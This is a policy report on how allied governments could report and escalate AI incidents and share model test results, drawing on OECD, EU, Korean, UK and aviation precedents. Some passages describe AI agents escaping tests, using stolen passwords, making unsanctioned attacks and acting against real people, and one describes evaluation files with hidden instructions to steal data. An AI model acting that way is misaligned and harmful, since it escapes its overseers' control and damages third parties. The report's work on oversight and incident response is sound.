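A report can therefore be complete without a date, a country or the name of the model or its developer. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, including users and victims, who may not know these details. Developers do know them, so allies should make these fields mandatory for frontier models, as Perset and colleagues allow governments to do. The form also has no dedicated field for whether the model had been released, whether its developer still controls it, or who may read the report. It invites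 reporters to list "steps to reproduce the incident", which makes sense for a faulty recruitment tool but is dangerous for a model that has helped someone make a weapon.

The form's definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

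- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. "Serious incident" appears only as a level in the severity field, between "incident" and "disaster". The form sets no thresholds in deaths or money for these levels, so two regulators could rate the same event differently.

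The OECD's definition of an incident is still wider than the legal triggers in Europe and California. The attack on Hugging Face would count as an incident because it harmed a company. A theft of model weights would count as at least a hazard as soon as the developer discovered it.

### Eight questions, three outcomes

Besides a common form, officials need a way to decide which incidents other countries need to hear about. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a sequence of questions for deciding this. Their principle is that governments should act internationally only when a national response would not be enough. An assessor can reach one of three outcomes: "escalate", where several governments mobilise to respond together; "alert", where they share information or offer help; and "discard", where no international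 action follows.

The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor records high, medium or low confidence. If the evidence is weak or disputed, the case stays open while investigators look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military and national security uses, but the proposal excludes nothing at this step.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of these means escalation, even if no harm has occurred.
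4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor combines incidents that have a common cause and occurred close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Is the harm severe? The assessor checks whether it belongs to one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, and rates it from one to five. A four or five in any category means escalation.
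6. Does containing it require other countries? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Other cross-border spread leads to an alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If a country's financial records were permanently corrupted and foreign systems depended on them, the assessor would escalate even after the incident was contained.
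8. Was it a near miss that others could repeat? If the harm would have reached level four or five, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, the assessor sends an alert. Otherwise the assessor discards the case.

For the seventh criterion, the team defines D as the share of the original state that cannot be recovered, from 0 (all of it can be recovered) to 1 (none of it can). The assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and restoring society. If a developer stops an agent but never regains control of it, D is near 0 for stopping the process and 1 for the other three.

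Nobody knows D in the first hours, so the assessor uses the highest value that the evidence allows and lowers it later. The idea comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent, keeping the option to act differently later has a value of its own. But the worst case for society is nearly always bad, so a cautious assessor could escalate too much.

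The attack on Hugging Face came after the framework and exposes an ambiguity in its third immediate trigger. OpenAI may well have been able to shut down its agents at any time, but its staff took days to notice what the agents were doing. It is unclear whether a developer that has not noticed an escape has a "confirmed ability" to end it. Allies would be safer assuming that it does not.

### The test on ten incidents

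Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten real cases, mostly from the AI Incident Database. They chose cases that covered the main types of severe risk and some unusual ones, such as several agents acting together and deliberate contamination of training data. They then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome would differ.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
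| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | 5, severity |
| xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | 6, cross-border spread |
| Researchers found an exposed database holding about 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm worldwide | Escalate | 6, cross-border spread |
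| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | 1, cause |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | 2, scope |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1, cause |
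| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign using AI-generated material | Escalate | 5, severity |
| A linked Russian network planted disinformation online for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5, severity |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable cause, such as the espionage case. It worked worst on psychological harm, because the severity scale measures visible outcomes and has no good category for distress or dependence on a chatbot. The framework also does not add up moderate harms across categories or give extra weight to child victims. In their main discussion, Gomez and colleagues say that neither the Grok images nor the chatbot cases reached level four, and that only cross-border spread caused them to escalate, but elsewhere in the paper they rate the combined harm of each at level four or above.

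The team broke the framework's rules when it discarded two of the cases. It discarded the military case as out of scope, although the second criterion excludes no domain and the case was probably the most severe of the ten. It also discarded the ricin plot without knowing whether the suspect had used AI, although the first criterion keeps a case open when AI's role is uncertain. The team suggests referring military cases to another body and adding a "hold for investigation" status.

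The Russian campaign revealed a different weakness in the framework, which has no way to reopen a 90-day window once it has closed. Investigators connected the campaign's parts months or years after they happened, long after the window had closed. Three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the connection, so better reports from developers would not have been enough.

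An assessor may also need to know whether the affected country can cope alone, which is hard to determine during an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 states report every year on their capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. Gomez and colleagues want a similar self-assessment for AI, and allies could start one among themselves.

The test is weak evidence that the framework works. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results from mostly public information, with no independent panel and no agreed right answers. The last two cases overlap, so there were only about nine distinct cases. Because nearly all were serious enough to attract wide attention, the test doesn't show how many minor incidents would cause false alarms.

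It is better evidence of where the framework fails, since one case is enough to show a gap in a rule. A more useful test would be to give officials in several countries the same incomplete facts and an hour to decide, then compare their answers.

### Four faults in existing triggers, and the rules other fields use

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU and Californian rules. They found four faults, each of which public health or finance has dealt with in some way.

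If a law makes reporting depend on harm, as the AI Act and California's law mostly do, the warning may come too late or not at all. For example, a developer can see that someone has copied its weights but may never learn how the thief used them.

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new human influenza subtype, however mild. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. It has 24 hours after the assessment to do so, even if officials have not confirmed the cause.

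The three immediate triggers are modeled on the list of four diseases, but they are harder to apply. Experts could argue for weeks about whether a chatbot's answer was "expert-level" help with a weapon, whereas a laboratory can identify smallpox. Allies could start with weight theft, the closest equivalent to a listed disease, because access logs can often show that someone copied the files. They would also need to shorten the developer's deadline, since a 24-hour rule between governments helps little if the developer has 15 days to tell the first government.

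Second, both laws mostly treat each incident separately. Millions of fake images can harm a large part of the population even if each one does limited harm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, requires firms to add up related incidents over a rolling six-month period and compare the total with the reporting threshold.

A bank can do this because it has records of its own failures. An AI developer can recognise a repeated fault in its own model but not in a competitor's, so a regulator or another central body would have to look for faults that recur across developers. The team's windows of 30 to 90 days are also shorter than the financial window, and its Russian case suggests that even six months may be too short.

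Third, officials cannot easily measure some thresholds. One of the AI Act's harms is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a lawyer might need weeks to establish. DORA turns "major incident" into figures that a firm can check quickly. If a failure affects a critical service, the tests include:

- more than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
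- effects in two or more EU member states
- an economic impact above €100,000

Numerical triggers alone are not enough. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is measurable but leaves out a great deal of harm. DORA's figures measure things a bank can observe, but an AI developer rarely knows what happened to its users' health. Gomez and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on substitutes that developers can observe, such as patterns in conversations. A substitute might miss some violations, so it should trigger a report but not be used to decide whether anyone broke the law.

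The fourth fault is treating a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, show possible signs of a mental health crisis. Under the sixth criterion, a harm like this would stay escalated permanently, because it never stops and already crosses borders.

Financial firms have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops either. They track losses against a normal level and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England likewise requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service is tolerable. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the research, Gomez and Machado call for agreed baselines for ongoing harms and rules on how large a change should trigger escalation.

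A baseline is much harder to set for AI than for fraud because developers measure different things. Anthropic reports how often conversations may distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a figure that cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's. A baseline may also make a certain number of psychiatric crises look acceptable, an ethical problem that financial losses do not raise in the same way.

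In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents can rise because AI has become more harmful, because more people use it or because more people report problems. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 range came from only 12 entries, some of which described whole groups of users. They therefore estimate use and harm separately, and don't classify a trend if the data are too poor. Regulators could apply the same method to mandatory reports if developers also reported how many people used each model.

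### Unresolved disputes over what counts

Researchers still disagree about what an incident is. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list several open questions:

- whether an event that could have caused harm, but did not, should count
- when an incident begins and ends
- whether a repeated failure is one incident or many
- how to count harm that one model causes to many people, or in many separate products

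The last two are practical problems, as the thousands of edits by OpenAI's agents on a German website showed. Sidhu and colleagues consider conflicting definitions worse than conflicting ways of sorting incidents, because a definition determines a company's legal duties, whereas a database can use several sorting schemes at once. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also treats the choice between precautionary and purely reactive incident management as contested.

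Allies can exchange reports before they settle these disputes. If each report lists actual and possible harm separately, each country can apply its own definition. If each report also has a reference number and lists related reports, each country can count them in its own way.

### A record that could go to every ally

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a test at a developer in country A on 4 May 2027. It uses a stolen password to enter the servers of a company in country B that manages appointments for clinics in B and C. The developer discovers this on 6 May and stops the agent on its own servers, but cannot rule out copies elsewhere. The third immediate trigger applies, so A's regulator escalates and sends a record with ten fields.

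| Field | Sent to every ally at once | Held back at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | A-2027-014, first version; no related reports known | Nothing |
| 2. Dates | Began 4 May, discovered 6 May, still open | Detailed activity logs |
| 3. Countries | Agent ran in A and entered servers in B; clinics affected in B and C | Exact locations of the servers |
| 4. Developer | Company name and an emergency contact | Names of the staff involved |
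| 5. Model | Unreleased research model that can act without supervision | Its design, size, training data and test scores |
| 6. Event and AI's role | Agent left a test and used a stolen password; high confidence that AI was the cause | The password, the software flaw and the agent's instructions |
| 7. Harm so far | 40 clinics lost their appointment lists for a day; no known injuries | Patient records; the name of the company in B |
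| 8. Possible harm | Theft of patient data; attacks on similar companies | Detailed assessment of the model's hacking skills |
| 9. Control | Agent stopped on the developer's servers; copies elsewhere not ruled out | How the developer's security works |
| 10. Trigger and request | Loss of control; please search networks for the attached signs of intrusion | Nothing |

The record requires the date, country, model and developer, which the OECD form leaves optional. It omits fields such as business function and usage rights, which officials do not need on the first day. The middle column reveals little beyond the existence of an unreleased model, so allies could probably agree to exchange its contents before they had a full confidentiality arrangement.

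Some of the withheld information should still go to particular people immediately. The maker of the faulty software needs the details of the flaw, and regulators in B and C need the name of the company that was attacked. A testing institute might later ask for the model's test scores, but no foreign regulator is likely to need the patient records. If the developer establishes on 9 May that there are no other copies, A sends a second version under the same reference number, and the allies can call off their searches.

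## Allies that test models but seldom require reports

In the hypothetical case above, country A could warn its allies because the developer had told A's regulator about the escape. Few governments outside the EU and three American states could count on such a report. Britain, Canada, Japan and several others have instead set up institutes that test frontier models with the developers' permission. These institutes can compare results without new laws. But most can test only what developers allow, and almost none can order a company to act on a bad result.

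### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, provides the best evidence on how many governments require reports. Its five researchers searched official sources up to 30 July for rules on general-purpose AI in jurisdictions without a frontier developer. They coded 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills provision by provision, and recorded a "confirmed absence" where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

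The sample consists of the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru. The researchers chose these places partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the results do not represent the world. A country qualified if no company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Published third-party estimates put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold. The UK qualified although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, presumably because an American company owns DeepMind.

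The researchers found 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 confirmed absences. "Operative" covers recommendations as well as duties, and three of the 27 provisions come from a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years. Because the sample has only twenty countries, the 78 absences must count something else, apparently laws and other texts that have no reporting provision.

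Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. In two of them, France and Germany, EU law applies directly. The other eight have no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

The remaining ten are not much better placed to receive reports from frontier developers. Only nine of the 27 provisions address the companies that supply AI models or systems, and only three of those nine, all EU law, are binding and in force. India and the EU each have five reporting provisions, but none of India's applies to a model's developer. Across the whole sample, 19 provisions set no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days.

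Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a review of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. The review, which used public information up to 31 August 2026, also found that fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The mapping study is a working paper, so its totals could change. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished arrangements with developers. It also takes some of its definitions from EU law, which favours the EU in comparisons, and it does not count duties to report that cover only near misses. The finding that no other jurisdiction in the sample compels developers to report is more certain than the totals, because a national law of that kind would be hard to miss.

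### What five allies ask of developers

South Korea comes closest to the European approach. Its AI Framework Act of 2025 and a 2026 decree impose binding duties to assess and manage risks. The decree's high-performance class covers only models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, are state of the art and meet a test of severity. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that computing threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the Korean class.

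The mapping study is inconsistent on whether Korea also requires developers to evaluate their models. Its abstract mentions no such duty outside the EU, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean Act as imposing one. The EU is therefore probably not the only jurisdiction that requires evaluations.

Neither the Korean Act nor the decree sets up a channel for incident reports. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The guidelines go further than the EU's rules by covering incidents that may occur, but they apply to banks and insurers, not to the companies that train models. In July 2026 the government was consulting on another rule, for operators of high-performance AI, which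 could fill part of the gap. Allies that want a common incident form have an unusually good opportunity in Korea, because officials there can still decide what information a report should include.

Twelve of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions on general-purpose AI are binding. They are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. In a non-binding template, the government's AI Security Institute asks firms to have procedures for reporting incidents, but does not ask them to report any. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

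Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. The government's firmest requirements apply to companies that sell it generative AI. Under a 2026 procurement guideline, officials check and test a system before its release and verify it again after a major model update. The guideline also requires incident reports, but only from public bodies and their suppliers. A Japanese expert told the mapping researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, such guidance might produce reports as reliably as a statute would elsewhere, and an ally that looked only for a law would underestimate the guidance.

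Canada has no provision for reporting serious incidents. It has a voluntary code for AI companies, but a Canadian expert said the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert also did not expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is to help companies bring AI to market. A national strategy published in 2026 promises to expand the country's testing institute.

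Australia has 45 provisions, but the binding ones apply only to particular sectors. An online safety standard, for example, covers suppliers of internet services. Australian guidance recommends that model suppliers have reporting procedures but does not specify which events they should report. The state of New South Wales goes further for its own use of AI and requires its agencies to assess whether a system resists being shut down, deceives people or tries to preserve itself. These rules apply to a developer only if it supplies the state.

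### Testing by permission

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a testing institute or an equivalent body. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The mapping researchers observed that governments tend to build testing capacity first and put off imposing duties on developers.

There is a reasonable case for testing models before writing rules. Officials who have never run an evaluation will struggle to write a good rule about one, and most of the rules in the study name a type of test without stating what counts as a pass. An institute can also start work without waiting for legislation. The drawback is that it has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

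The British institute, UK AISI, tests what models can do, how much they would help an attacker, and how well their safeguards work. It has no statutory mandate and depends on companies to submit their models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, by the time it signed the latest three agreements. Developers also give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards, so testers can measure dangerous abilities that the public version would refuse to show. Officials would learn less under a law that gave them access only to the finished product. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

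Voluntary cooperation can also get flaws fixed. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the British and American institutes helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities. A company has good reason to accept free expert help with a flaw it already wants to fix, but less reason to accept advice to delay a profitable model.

If a company ignores a finding, an institute can publish it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Other governments, customers and journalists could use that result, but the institute could not have ordered OpenAI to withdraw or retrain the model.

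Testing institutes can also cause incidents. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. There were nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to the mapping study. Any agreement between allies on incident reports should therefore cover government testers as well as companies, particularly if the institutes start sharing unreleased models with one another.

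### The institutes' network

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It first met in San Francisco that November. Progress then slowed. According to slides by Korean AISI, South Korea's testing institute, between the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and that July the network had not settled who would chair it.

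The members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and agreed to concentrate on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became its coordinator.

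The network's published work consists of joint tests and technical advice, which bind neither developers nor members. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, which is for outside evaluators, covers how to choose a test that fits the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, and bring out a model's full ability, as well as what to record. The members plan to work on AI agents next. If evaluators in several countries follow the guidance, their results should become easier to compare, even where the law requires no evaluation.

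### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint exercises. The table combines details from the network's reports and the Korean slides.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Handling harmful requests; cybersecurity | 10 |
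| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two others for hacking | Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

In a 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same public tests. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists their scores separately. The pilot is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still the clearest evidence of how much competent teams can disagree.

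| Team | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to two small technical choices: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how long the model's response could be. After they fixed this, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

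The gap in reading comprehension scores had a different cause, and nobody could simply correct it. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompts, while the other two teams used basic ones. A high score from careful prompting shows what a model can do for a skilled user, but a lower score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. A regulator worried about a capable attacker would want the higher score.

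In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) studied whether results changed with the language of the test, and how well AI models graded answers compared with people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes separate analyses for Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The Korean slides list the main difficulties as imperfect translation, subjective grading and the limits of automatic scoring.

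The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, translated from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some were open requests to commit a crime. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

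Singapore ran the main tests for every language, and native speakers at the other institutes graded the results in their own languages. A large closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open model passed between 14% and 35%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations, the best pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool.

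Two other AI models graded the same work. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and both were usually too lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automatic grading in those languages could give an ally results that were wrong about a third of the time.

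The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows why the people who know a language should also interpret the scores. On some tasks, the agents scored higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadians concluded that the models were not good enough at Farsi to follow the attacker's hidden instructions, and expected them to become less safe as they improved. Someone who saw only the pass rates could have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

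The British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models on hacking challenges. They started from identical settings and then changed one at a time. Most changes made little difference, but raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success rate and had little effect on Model F's. The closing summary of the published report swaps the two models. Faults in the test environment also affected the results. A search of the logs found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one challenge, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

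Allies that agree on common test settings will have to revise them often, because some of these lessons will not last. In 2025, doubling the amount of text the agents could process brought almost no extra successes. A year later, UK AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power AI agents could use during a test changed their measured ability and even how fast the field appeared to be advancing.

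Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no joint exercise published since then. They also found that the lead institutes ran the models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The United States did not take part in that exercise, although the teams used American code for one of the hacking tests.

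Adan and colleagues argue that an institute without direct access to models can neither choose what to test nor repeat a test when a new model comes out. They recommend that every participant get direct access and lead at least one part of an exercise. The records do not show whether Canada chose its smaller role. A small institute might reasonably prefer to leave the computing to someone else, as long as it can get the logs.

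### British and American tests before release

All the models named in the network's reports were already public, but Britain and the United States have jointly tested models before release. Their institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published accounts of the tests in November and December that year.

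Those are the only joint pre-release tests in UK AISI's list of publications up to October 2026. The two institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. But UK AISI published its 2026 evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own. The institutes may still be privately testing the most capable American models together before release, particularly now that CAISI can work in classified facilities, but the public record does not show that this has become routine.

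### Sharing results without a reporting law

Governments need no legislation to exchange test results. In May 2026 the British institute agreed to share research findings with Australia's, and a month later the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. An institute that received an unreleased model in confidence would probably also need the developer's consent before sharing its findings, which may be harder to get than agreement between governments. Allies could ask for that consent at the start by naming partner institutes in each access agreement.

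The institutes would also have to decide how much to send. In an essay for the network, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, and techniques for defeating safeguards. If Singapore had sent Canberra only its first mathematics score from the pilot, Australian officials would have thought the model weaker than it was. This suggests that each result should at least come with the model version, the instructions, the limits on length, the number of attempts and any faults in the test.

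The EU's powers could make its allies' tests more effective. The AI Office belongs to the network and can demand information about a model or have it restricted. If the British institute found a dangerous ability in a model on sale in Europe, it could tell the AI Office, which could then investigate under EU law. The result would not bind the Office, since a foreign test has no legal effect unless domestic law gives it one. The Office could share less freely in return, because it must keep the information it collects confidential.

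Even a well-run exchange of test results would not replace incident reports. An institute that tests a model in March will not learn from that test that someone stole the weights in June, or that an agent escaped during the developer's own experiments. Access is also least certain when a company expects a bad result, because it can delay or decline the test. If Britain legislates on testing before release, it could require incident reports in the same law. The institute would then have a legal right to both test results and incident reports, and could still use voluntary agreements for deeper access that the law might not secure.

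## Accepting another country's assessment: the example of aviation

Mutual recognition would give a foreign institute's test results the legal effect they now lack. The United States and the European Union have had such an agreement for aircraft since 2011. The arrangement spares regulators much duplicate work, but two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how much an importing regulator can miss when it relies on others to point out what is new. Frontier AI so far meets few of the conditions that make such reliance reasonable.

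### What the two sides accept

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator must find that its design meets safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Under a treaty, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's findings and approvals on terms set out in annexes.

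The United States and Europe each keep their own standards for aircraft. When an American company wants to sell an aircraft in Europe, the FAA checks it against American rules and also certifies to EASA that it meets European rules. By contrast, under the American state laws on AI, a state that designates a federal rule gives up its own rule on incident reports.

The FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out three routes to approval. The FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets the limits on the importing authority's work.

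| Route | Typical use | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair designs | Nothing, and the company does not apply |
| Streamlined validation | New propellers and piston engines without unusual features; simple changes that need a new certificate | Issues its own certificate without a technical review, after at most 8 hours' work for a new product or 4 for a change |
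| Technical validation | New airliners, novel technology | Examines selected areas, doing at most 25% of the work of a full certification |

A major change to an existing aircraft needs technical validation if it meets any of ten criteria, which include new technology, a novel use of old technology, a new exemption from the rules, and anything on the importing authority's own list of safety concerns. The exporting authority decides whether a change meets the criteria. If the importing authority doubts the decision, it can mark the project for a later audit, but must meanwhile proceed under the exporting authority's classification. EASA's pilots usually fly a new American airliner to familiarize themselves with it, but may not use those flights to repeat the FAA's checks.

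### The checks behind the trust, and the powers each side kept

Each authority first had to show the other that its certification system worked. Each can still take part in the other's internal quality audits and read the reports, and each checks a sample of the other's simpler approvals afterwards. They must tell each other about significant changes to their legal duties, organisation or delegation of work to companies. If one believes that the other is no longer competent in some area, the two agree on a plan to correct the problem, and a joint board takes up the case if the plan fails. They also help each other get access to companies and technical data.

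The agreement lets each side set its own level of safety and change its rules even if the other objects. If talks about a disputed approval fail, either side can suspend acceptance on 30 days' notice, and it can end the whole agreement on 60 days' notice. Because aircraft already approved keep their certificates in both cases, a separate power is more useful in an emergency. It lets either side act against a danger immediately and inform the other within 15 days.

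Under one clause in the annex, the two authorities exchange the reports of failures and defects that they receive from manufacturers, and this exchange fulfills a manufacturer's duty to report to the foreign authority. An AI developer under a similar rule would report an incident once, to its home regulator. This would work only if the home regulator can demand the report and reliably passes it on, and no American federal office can yet demand one. Until one can, New York's requirement that the developer send the copies itself is safer.

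### What Europe took on trust in the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to both authorities in June 2012 and received both approvals in March 2017. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency's team concentrated in this first review on the main new features brought to its attention, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays.

The aircraft also had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Nobody had adequately flagged it to EASA as new or critical. MCAS took its data from a single sensor, and a faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major" when it could have been "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the lower rating allowed a less rigorous analysis. EASA had relied on other people's judgement about what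 needed close examination, as well as on their tests.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash. The EU's regulator, EASA, did so a day later, and the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, followed the day after that. The aviation safety agreement between the US and the EU did not prevent EASA from acting before the FAA.

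EASA then made its own assessment, which took about 20 experts about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They reviewed Boeing's corrections and the rest of the flight control system, and audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight computer. "We carried out our own flight tests and simulator sessions", said Patrick Ky, EASA's director, in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). However, the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator, so for one type of failure EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities.

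The second review found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the aircraft's stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, without a command from the pilots. Some of the results predicted in Boeing's documents differed from what EASA's pilots saw in the simulator. EASA also prohibited a kind of precision navigation because Boeing had not run suitable tests of sensor failures and EASA's own tests did not fully support its use. The FAA published its final approval of the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021.

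Ky told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced European involvement in American projects, and that EASA would now be more independent. The MAX is weaker evidence against recognition than his testimony suggests. EASA had looked at how Boeing applied the wiring rules during the original approval and still missed the wiring fault, so a full European certification might have missed MCAS too. EASA's web page *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, updated in March 2026, still describes the two authorities' plan to accept more approvals without further technical review, depending on risk.

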